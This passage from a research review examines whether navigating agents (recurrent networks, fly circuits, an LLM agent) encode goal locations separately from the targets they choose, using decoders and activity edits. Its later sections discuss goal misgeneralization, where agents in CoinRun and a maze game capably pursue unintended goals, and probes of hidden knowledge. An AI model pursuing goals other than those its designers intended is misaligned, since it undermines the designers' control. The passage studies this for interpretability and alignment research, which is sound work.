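where $g$ and $m$ are the sine and cosine of the goal direction and of the upcoming movement. If $\beta_j$ is clearly different from zero, the unit varies with goal direction even among steps with the same movement. The more closely the two are correlated, the less certain this estimate is. In a simple case with one component of each, a correlation of $r$ multiplies the standard error by $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is 3.2 when $r = 0.95$. The experimenter then needs about ten times as many recordings for the same precision.

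Controlling for a single movement is not enough, because an agent that turns left now may intend to go to the right once it passes the corner. But later positions are closer to the goal, and controlling for the agent's position on arrival would remove the goal's location from the analysis. Regression can therefore show that a code reflects more than the next few steps, but only a task with a site the agent is not pursuing can separate the goal it knows from the target it has chosen.

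### Separate codes and mixed ones

A network might hold both a memory of A and a code for the chosen target. When the agent pursues A, both predict A's direction, so ridge regression will generally give some weight to each. If the agent then pursues B to the north while A is to the east, a decoder that gives 30% of its weight to the memory would output 0.3 for the east component and 0.7 for the north, which is 23 degrees east of north. The percentage would depend partly on how strong and noisy each code is, so it wouldn't measure how much the agent relies on either. The experimenter also has to look at single trials, because an average of north-east could come from a decoder that outputs east on half of them and north on the other half.

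A clearer test is to fit two new decoders to trials of both kinds, one for A's direction and one for the direction of the chosen target. If each works equally well whichever site the agent pursues, the network encodes both directions in a stable form. If A's direction can be read on both kinds of trial but only with a different decoder for each, the network still encodes it, but in a form that depends on which site the agent is pursuing. A decoder fitted only to trials with A as the target would then fail on the other trials, wrongly suggesting that the agent had forgotten A.

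Showing that the agent uses separate codes for remembered locations and its chosen target requires editing each one. Suppose the experimenter edits the agent's memory of A while it is on its way to B. Its path to B should not change, but it should go to the wrong place when A is later rewarded. Editing the chosen target instead should redirect the agent at once, but it should still be able to find A later. Either result alone is weaker evidence. For example, an edit that redirects the agent at once may also have changed its memory.

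Banino and colleagues supplied only part of this evidence when they replaced the goal code in their agent. The replacement showed that stored content can steer the agent, but the agent had no other goal to pursue instead. Whenever the slot held a code during training, the agent could earn more reward by going to the encoded place, so for this agent "the goal is there" and "go there" meant the same thing. A better experiment would use an agent with two goal slots and a signal that selects between them. Replacing the code in the unselected slot should have no effect until the signal selects that slot.

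### Cue and choice in a T-shaped maze

Jude and Hennig (2020), in *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks*, studied a network that receives a cue and later has to make a choice. The agent walks up the stem of a T-shaped maze and hears a tone halfway. A low tone means the rewards are on the left arm, and a high tone means they are on the right. Five steps later, at the top of the stem, the agent has to turn. Both arms lead back to the start.

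The network is an LSTM with 380 units that receives only the wall colours in four directions and the tone. It first learned to predict the next wall colours on set routes. It then learned the value of each action from reward, while continuing to predict colours, and eventually chose the correct arm every time.

Jude and Hennig scored each unit on two indices. For turns, they averaged its activity between the tone and the top of the stem, separately for trials with right and left turns, and computed

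$$DI_{\text{turn}} = \frac{F_{\text{right}} - F_{\text{left}}}{F_{\text{right}} + F_{\text{left}}}$$

The second index has the same form but compares activity at the cue point with activity at the choice point. More units had strong preferences on this index than on the first. Jude and Hennig describe these units as selective for the cue or choice phase of the task, consistent with recordings from rats.

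Neither index separates the tone the agent heard from the turn it has chosen. The trained agent always turns the way the tone indicates, so a unit that prefers right turns may be storing the high tone. The cue and choice points are also in different places, so any unit active at only one of them will count as phase-selective even if it responds only to location. A second signal that sometimes reverses the meaning of the tones would separate tone from turn, because a high tone would then precede a left turn on some trials.

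Of the 163 units with a place field at the start, 59.5% were active there only in connection with one particular arm. These units may well reflect the arm the agent has just left rather than its destination, since the agent also passes the start at the end of each loop. An agent that is just setting out can't know where it will go, because the program chooses the tone at random and plays it halfway up the stem.

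Jude and Hennig stopped the agent at the top of the stem and let the network continue to run. The output of a decoder fitted to predict the agent's next location moved down the arm that the tone had indicated, then jumped to the other arm and followed it towards the start, and later returned to the first arm. Similar sweeps occur in rats that pause at a junction. The sweeps didn't appear in networks trained only on reward, so learning to predict the wall colours seems to be essential. In a network trained only on prediction, the decoder's output swept down only the indicated arm.

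The sweep into the other arm shows that activity can represent a place the agent is neither occupying nor about to visit, but not that the network compares the arms before choosing. In the published example, the agent reaches the junction at step 9, and the output doesn't jump to the other arm until after step 14. In normal running, the agent turns as soon as it reaches the junction, so it would already have chosen by then.

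### Heading, goal and steering in flies

Experiments on fruit flies have separated some of these quantities more clearly than experiments on trained networks. In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tethered flies on a ball that turned under their feet. The flies faced a screen with a bright bar that served as a distant landmark, like the sun. Flies in this setup often walk for hundreds of body lengths in one seemingly arbitrary direction.

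Two groups of neurons, EPG and FC2, each had a bump of activity whose position represented a compass direction. While a fly walked straight, both bumps stayed in place. The experimenters then jumped the bar by 90 degrees, as if the fly had suddenly turned, and held it there for two seconds. The EPG bump moved by about 90 degrees with the fly's apparent heading, while the FC2 bump on average stayed where it was. The fly then turned back to its earlier direction. Stimulating FC2 neurons at two places about half the structure's width apart made flies adopt headings that differed by 166 degrees on average, close to the expected difference of roughly 180.

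A third group, PFL3, receives both signals. Mussells Pires and colleagues model the activity of each cell as

$$f\big(\cos(H - H_{\text{pref}}) + d\cos(G - G_{\text{pref}})\big)$$

where $H$ is the fly's heading, $G$ is its goal direction, $H_{\text{pref}}$ and $G_{\text{pref}}$ are the cell's preferred values, $d$ sets the relative strength of the goal input and $f$ is a nonlinear function. Some of these cells project to the left side of the brain and others to the right. If the fly is facing to the right of its goal, the left group is more active in total and the fly turns left. The circuit thus converts two allocentric directions into an egocentric command. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* follows the pathway further, to a neuron called DNa02 that controls steering. The experimenters recorded from it while shifting the fly's heading signal by stimulating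 other neurons, a close biological counterpart to editing one code in an agent's network.

These results separate heading, goal and steering, but "goal" here means the direction the fly has chosen. Mussells Pires and colleagues defined it as the fly's average heading during a straight stretch, and they analysed only jumps after which the fly clearly turned back. They note that the fly may not store its goal in FC2 activity. The bump sometimes drifted while the fly's longer-term direction seemed unchanged, and they suggest that connection strengths or molecules inside the cells could hold the memory. If so, decoding the activity would reveal the chosen direction but not the remembered one. An agent is less likely to keep such a memory in its weights, because they don't change during an episode.

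Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, independently found that PFL3 cells compare heading with goal, and that flies often failed to correct for a jump. Their analysis of corrected jumps covers 157 of 701 jumps by 90 degrees and 91 of 624 by 180 degrees. A fly that doesn't turn back may have lost its goal, or it may still have the goal but not be acting on it. Westeinde and colleagues favour something like the second explanation. Their model has a scaling factor for the total input to the steering cells, which they suggest could reflect how committed the fly is to a remembered goal. The cells' voltage changed less after uncorrected jumps during meandering than after corrected ones during straight walking, which fits weak commitment but doesn't exclude a lost goal. The evidence for a retained goal would be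 stronger if the FC2 bump stayed in place after an uncorrected jump and the fly later resumed its old direction.

Models of the insect brain show how a circuit could separate knowing a direction from choosing it. In *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation*, one set of neurons holds a vector pointing home, and a separate memory holds vectors to other places. The animal's state determines which vectors reach the steering neurons. While the simulated insect explores, none do, so it can keep track of home without going there. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* starts with a minimal circuit of separate compass, goal and steering neurons and generalises it to a range of circuits with the same function. Behaviour alone therefore can't identify the circuit, and a trained network can arrange the same computation in even more ways than an insect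 brain can.

### What if there are only dispositions to act?

The tests above look for knowledge that is separate from the decision to act on it, but a network trained end to end may have no such knowledge. Reward training adjusts the network based on what it does, so it doesn't require the network to store a fact separately from its uses. On this view, saying that an agent knows where A is means only that it would go there if doing so were rewarded. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) illustrates this with a simple example of random walks along a line with two goals. The average step and its spread determine how likely a walk is to reach each goal, but neither parameter is a goal's location.

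Some findings in trained networks support this view. Fang and Rajan conclude that their transformer uses neither standard model-free learning, which stores how good each action is, nor standard model-based planning, which simulates actions with a model of the environment. Its memory holds partly completed computations along with raw experience. For example, the marks on stored moves in the branching mazes are part fact and part instruction. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that a recurrent agent with no explicit model of its world can behave as if it plans. They found that the units carrying past positions overlapped with those carrying future ones, though less so at longer time offsets.

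Fang and Rajan also provide evidence against the simplest version of the view. They trained a table that stores the value of each action in each place on the same experience as the transformer. Such a table is about as close as a learner can get to pure dispositions. In the branching mazes, the table did about as well as the transformer from places visited before a reward. It did worse from places visited only after the last reward, because it had learned nothing about how to get back from them. The transformer apparently inferred that it could reverse its moves, so its abilities went beyond the actions that its experience in that maze had reinforced.

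This view is most plausible for an agent with one fixed goal, such as the water-maze agent. It is less plausible for an agent that may have to go to either of two sites, A and B, whose locations change. Such an agent can have the same memory state after two different histories only if the same actions would be right after both, whatever happens next. If A was in a different place in each history, the right actions differ once A is rewarded, so the memory states must differ even while the agent is heading for B. Even if the agent's knowledge consists of dispositions to act, it is still information about where A is, and a decoder may be able to read it.

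It remains uncertain whether the network keeps information about A's location separate from the agent's pursuit of B. With 25 cells for A and 24 for B, there are 600 arrangements. The network could have an unrelated activity pattern for each, or one set of patterns for A that stays the same wherever B is. An experimenter can distinguish these by fitting a decoder for A's location with B in some cells and testing it with B in others. The decoder will work in the new cells only if the patterns for A are stable. But even a stable pattern could be tied to action. If every edit that moves the decoded location of A also disturbs the agent's current journey to B, the network doesn't keep information about A separate from what the agent is doing.

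## When an agent goes to the wrong place, does it still know where the goal is?

Some agents that go to the wrong place still encode the goal's location. One maze-solving network sometimes walks to an empty corner even though some of its units track the goal's true position, and experimenters can redirect it by changing the activity of a single unit. Another agent, which runs past its goal in a video game, seems to have no usable record of the goal's location, but the evidence for this is weaker. Both agents can see their surroundings at every step, so these results are better evidence about visible goals than about remembered ones.

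### Capable agents with the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on games with computer-generated levels. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In a maze game, the agent controlled a mouse that had to reach a piece of cheese, which was always in the top-right corner during training. The researchers then placed the coin and the cheese at random. The agents still avoided obstacles and found their way through mazes, but they generally went to the end of the level or to the top-right corner.

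Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent in a new situation earns little reward because it capably pursues something other than what the designers rewarded. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent does nothing sensible, for example because it has memorised one route and gets stuck elsewhere. Both failures lower the agent's score, so *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also scores its agents on the unintended goal, and finds that they remain capable enough to pursue it.

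The formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$. One is that the agent is heading for some target, and the other is that it follows a fixed rule, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn left". Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward is low and, on average,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

where the two sides are the probabilities of the path under the first and the second explanation. Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on paths they had programmed in a small grid world. It gave a path to the goal's old location a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, and a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route only 7%. But the definition concerns behaviour alone, so it treats an agent that never registers the coin like one that registers it and runs past.

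Competence doesn't show that an agent knows where the goal is, either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a proof that an agent robustly capable in an environment must have learned how that environment works, but points out that the proof takes the agent's goal as given. An agent that can reach the corner of any maze must have learned about walls and movement, but it can do this without registering the cheese.

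### Decodable or not, pursued or not

In the table below, "goal" means the one the designers intended, at its new location.

| | Agent goes to the goal | Agent goes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder finds the goal's location | The agent may be using this information, but only an intervention can show that it does | The information is available, but the agent isn't acting on it or can't use it |
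| Decoder fails | The decoder missed the information, or the agent reaches the goal by habit or because it is on the way | The agent doesn't have the information, or the decoder missed it |

Cases where an agent goes to the wrong place but a decoder can still recover the goal's location from its internal activity help separate what the agent knows from what it chooses. Cases where the decoder also fails are the easiest to misread, because the agent not knowing where the goal is seems to explain both the failed decoding and the wrong destination.

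If a policy is a decision tree, we can rule out hidden knowledge without a decoder because a tree, unlike a neural network, has a list of tests we can inspect. A tree without memory can't respond to an object that none of its tests checks for. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision tree policy trained in a grid world where the goal was always at the top right. Each branch tests whether a particular object is at a particular position in the agent's 3 by 3 view. The tree solved that layout, but its tests show that the agent had not learned to seek the goal in general.

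### Does the CoinRun agent register the coin?

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) conclude that their CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. They studied whether such an agent could ask for help in unfamiliar situations. They trained one agent with the coin at the end of the level and an expert with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose that agent's next action.

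At first, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take. It rarely asked when it came across a coin in the middle of a level, and asked most often at the far right wall. Trinh and colleagues suggest that it may have realised there was no coin to find. A simpler explanation is that training episodes ended when the agent touched the coin beside that wall, so it had little experience of what to do there.

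An anomaly detector on the activity of the agent's penultimate layer worked better than the previous method, but no better than asking at random times. The requests were not correlated with a coin appearing mid-level.

The main evidence comes from two more networks, which were trained by reward on levels with randomly placed coins to decide when the expert should take over. One received the game image as input, and the other received only the first agent's internal representation of it.

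| What the helper network sees | Asks for help when the coin is present | Asks when the coin is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| Agent's internal representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The second network tended to trigger requests for help near ledges, whether or not there was a coin. Trinh and colleagues infer that it could not respond to the coin because the representation did not encode it.

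This evidence is indirect because it doesn't come from a decoder fit for the coin. The second network learned from reward, and coins were often on ledges, so asking near ledges already worked very well. It may not have learned to use a faint signal for the coin because doing so would have added little reward. The claim also can't apply to the whole agent, because the coin is in the image and some trace of it probably reaches the first layers, even if later ones discard it.

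Langosco and colleagues' results suggest that the coin had some influence on their agents. They calculated how often an agent that ignored the coin would miss it. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than that. But the critic's value estimates were on average no different with a coin in view, although they were much higher at the end of the level.

The critic's wrong goal also differed from the actor's. The critic gave the highest value to positions just in front of the end wall. When the experimenters made that wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases, away from the positions its critic valued most. A decoder fitted to the critic's output would therefore have poorly predicted where this agent was going.

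### Channels that track the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. During its training, the cheese was somewhere in the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right. The agent sees an image of the whole maze at every step, and its network has 15 image-processing layers and no recurrence.

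To see when the agent pursues the cheese, Mini and colleagues selected 5,239 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge, excluding mazes with cheese in the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the selected mazes. It was more likely to do so when three distances were short: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps to the cheese from the point where the paths diverge, and the straight-line distance to the cheese from that same point. These distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. The agent therefore pursues the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, rather than having a single wrong goal, and sometimes it reaches neither.

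A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of units that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese and found 11 channels in which the activity moved with it.

An untrained network could also pass this test. An image-processing layer keeps the spatial arrangement of the picture, so a random filter that happens to respond to the cheese's colour will be active wherever the cheese is. The evidence that this network uses the channels comes from code substitution. In 200 mazes, Mini and colleagues replaced the activity of the 11 channels with activity recorded in other mazes. The most likely action at the point where the paths diverge changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

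A second comparison, over every open square of 30 mazes, gave a weaker result. Replacing the cheese-tracking channels' activations with those from mazes with cheese in random places changed action probabilities by 1.26% on average, compared with 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. The cheese-tracking channels evidently carry other information too, and Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the result is weaker than their hypothesis would predict. A small average is unsurprising, though, because at most squares the agent would move the same way wherever the cheese was.

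Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, a single unit in one channel, to a high value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze. They measured this with the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to the target. Across 13 by 13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These figures are per-step probabilities, not success rates. At 0.695 per step, the agent has a less than 1 in 1,000 chance of following a 20-step path without deviating, although it can stray and still arrive later. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must also locate the cheese in other ways.

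The edits seem to change the network's information about where the cheese is more than they directly change where the agent chooses to go. The agent tends to ignore an edit that targets a location far from its usual path to the corner, just as it tends to ignore real cheese there. Mini and colleagues also measured how adding cheese to a maze changes the layer's activity. Subtracting that change while the agent chose its actions usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese.

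This is the best evidence so far for the top right cell of the table. The channels mark where the cheese is, and something later in the network determines whether the agent goes there. The evidence is incomplete because Mini and colleagues don't report how accurately the channels locate the cheese in the mazes where the agent goes to the corner. If the signal is weaker in those mazes, the agent's failure to go to the cheese could be due more to perception than to choice.

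A separate influence seems to draw the agent to the corner. Mini and colleagues derived another activity pattern by comparing a maze with a version whose open path extended further into the corner. Adding this pattern made the agent more likely to go to the corner, even when they also subtracted the cheese pattern. But subtracting the corner pattern didn't make the agent avoid the corner, and adding the cheese pattern didn't make it more likely to go to the cheese. Neither pattern can therefore be used to both strengthen and weaken the agent's tendency to go to a place.

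The maze and CoinRun results may differ because the agents trained differently. In the 5 by 5 region, the cheese could be in any of up to 25 squares, so the maze agent had to locate it to finish quickly, whereas the CoinRun agent could collect every coin by running right. Two of Langosco and colleagues' other maze agents, trained with cheese in only the top-right square or the top-right 2 by 2 squares, never pursued cheese outside the corner region. Repeating the substitution experiment on those two would show whether their networks also track that cheese.

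### When vision and the goal vector disagree

An agent can also go to the wrong place because it receives false information. In *A deep reinforcement learning account of competition and integration*, Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2026) reused their task with a fixed, unmarked goal in a room with coloured walls. At each step, the agent now receives both an image and a goal vector, made up of the distance to the goal, the goal's compass direction and the agent's own heading. Separate streams process the image and the vector, then feed a shared layer of 50 units. The agent has no memory and uses the allocentric action set from their earlier experiments.

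Some agents always received both signals, the images and the vector, during training. For others, one signal was off for 10 trials in every 30, so they had to learn to navigate with either. After training, the second group could find the goal nearly perfectly with one signal. The first group reached it in about 56% of trials with images alone and 39% with the vector alone, though this difference was not statistically significant. The low success rate with the vector is surprising because the vector alone is enough to solve the task. The first group had learned to use the two signals in combination and navigated poorly when one was missing.

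Vijayabaskaran and Cheng created a conflict by rotating the vector given to agents from the second group so that it pointed away from the goal, while the images stayed correct. With the rotated vector alone, success fell quickly as the angle increased. With both signals, the agents did better and reached the goal more often than chance, even though they had never trained on conflicting signals. So the agents did not rely only on the vector or only on the images, which would have been enough to reach the goal. The published success rates don't show whether the agents compromised between the signals at each step or switched between them.

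The place-like units in the shared layer give clearer evidence. If the agent is one metre south of the goal, the correct vector points north. Rotating that vector by 90 degrees to point east gives the agent the vector it would normally receive one metre west of the goal. A unit that is usually active west of the goal should then be active south of it. When the agents had only the vector, the centres of the units' active regions did move around the goal, by almost exactly the angle of rotation. When the agents also had images, many regions moved much less and some stayed in place. The number of place-like units also fell as the conflict grew, so some units lost their clear spatial pattern.

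In the vector-only test, the agent could be described as wrong about either the goal's location or its own. The experiment can't separate these descriptions because the agent's inputs and actions depend only on the relation between the two locations. When the agent receives both signals and goes wrong, the image stream still contains the correct information. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng did not decode goal direction, but fitting a decoder to each stream before the streams merge could test whether the network holds two conflicting directions at once. The result would concern which information the agent relies on, which is a different question from which goal it pursues, the one raised by the maze network's behaviour.

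Another of their experiments gives a reason for caution about the top right cell. Some agents always had both signals during training, but their vector was very inaccurate and pointed to a slightly different place at each step. In the test, the experimenters gave these agents no images and a perfectly accurate vector, with the exact distance and direction to the goal. The agents did no better than a network with random weights. A decoder could presumably have read the distance and direction from the first layer of the vector stream, but the rest of the network had learned to ignore them.

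### A language model's map of the grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, from February 2026, compares an agent's actions with a map decoded from its activity. The agent, OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B, receives the whole grid as text, reasons in words and then chooses one move. A move that is wrong in the real grid might be sensible on the agent's internal map.

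The researchers recorded activity in the middle of the network just before the model began to reason. A multilayer decoder took this activity and one cell's coordinates, and predicted whether the cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. Repeating this for every cell produced a map. Across grid sizes, the decoder correctly labelled 83% to 99% of goal cells and 72% to 100% of agent cells, though these figures overstate its precision because it also gave those labels to neighbouring cells. Overall accuracy was about 70%, peaking at 75.7% in 11 by 11 grids.

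A linear decoder reached only 39.1% in those grids, and the researchers conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. The comparison doesn't show this, because a linear decoder would do badly even if the model encoded the goal's coordinates in the simplest possible way. It adds up weighted activities and coordinates, so it can't properly check whether a given cell matches a location stored in the activity.

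Next, the researchers chose the most probable cell for the agent and for the goal, and worked out the best moves on the decoded map. Of the model's actions, 82.5% were optimal on this map, compared with about 87% on the real grid. When they used 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions for the agent and the goal, more of the actions were optimal on the decoded maps than on the real grid. But extra candidates give every action more chances to count as optimal, so this result should be compared with the result for random candidates near the true positions.

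On average, 57.9% of the actions that were mistakes in the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers take this to mean that inaccurate internal maps explain a substantial share of the failures. That may be right, but chance could account for much of the 57.9%. In open space, two of the four moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so many wrong moves will be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. In the largest grids, 60.1% of the mistakes in the real grid were optimal on the decoded map, and a similar share of the mistakes on the decoded map, 61.1%, were optimal in the real grid.

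The evidence that the model uses the decoded map is weak. The researchers moved the agent or the goal to create a second version of a grid, then replaced some of the model's activity on the first version with its activity on the second. In 456 runs, replacing activity in any single layer they tested never changed the action. The action changed only when they replaced activity in all layers at once, and only at the tokens for the grid or just before the action. Replacing everything the network computes from the text of the grid is close to giving it a different grid, so this doesn't show that the decoded map guides the model's choice.

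In the same work, some grids had a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of these trials, but it picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its mistakes were moves towards the key. Applying the goal decoder during those detours would test whether the goal's location can still be decoded.

### From a goal in view to a goal in memory

None of these agents had to remember where the goal was. Langosco and colleagues removed the recurrent parts of the network design they used, so their agents respond only to the current image. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng supplied the goal vector at every step, and the language model received the full grid. The researchers who tested the language model also tried hiding the parts of the grid it had not yet seen, but it walked into walls and towards dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a more capable model from late 2025,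 also headed for known dead ends and backtracked needlessly, so the researchers left this version of the task for later work.

The maze network's result will therefore probably carry over only partly to recurrent agents. The cheese is in every image the maze network receives, so the network gets its location again at each step, even if it did not use it at the step before. A recurrent agent has to store the location once the goal is out of view, and training does not reward it for doing so if the goal was always in the same corner. An agent that passes its goal and continues to the corner may therefore be more like the blind agents that seem to forget their detours. It could still retain some trace of the goal, as even a random recurrent network might. The editing methods should carry over better than the findings, because they can be applied to any hidden state.

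Such an agent could still know where the goal is even if a decoder failed to find it. The information could be in a layer the experimenter didn't record, or in a form the decoder can't use. The result may also depend on when the recording is made. In the language model, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it, although the grid was still in the model's input, while the next move became easier to decode. A decoder can also fail because of the levels it was fitted to. In levels like those used in training, the goal never moves, so a decoder can succeed by always giving the same answer and will then fail when the goal is elsewhere.

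In a simulator, a stricter test is to move a recurrent agent along the same path twice, with the goal visible beside the path in one run and absent in the other, then compare the hidden states once the goal is out of view. If the states are identical, no decoder could tell the runs apart, and the agent has kept no information about the goal. If they differ, it has kept some, but perhaps only that it saw the goal, not where it was.

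To test whether the agent could use that trace to navigate, the experimenter can freeze the recurrent weights, as Xu and Barak did, and train only a new output layer with goals in random places. Suppose the agent learns to return to goals it has passed, and an untrained recurrent network with the same kind of output layer does not. Then the original agent's memory held usable information about the goal's location while its policy took it to the corner.
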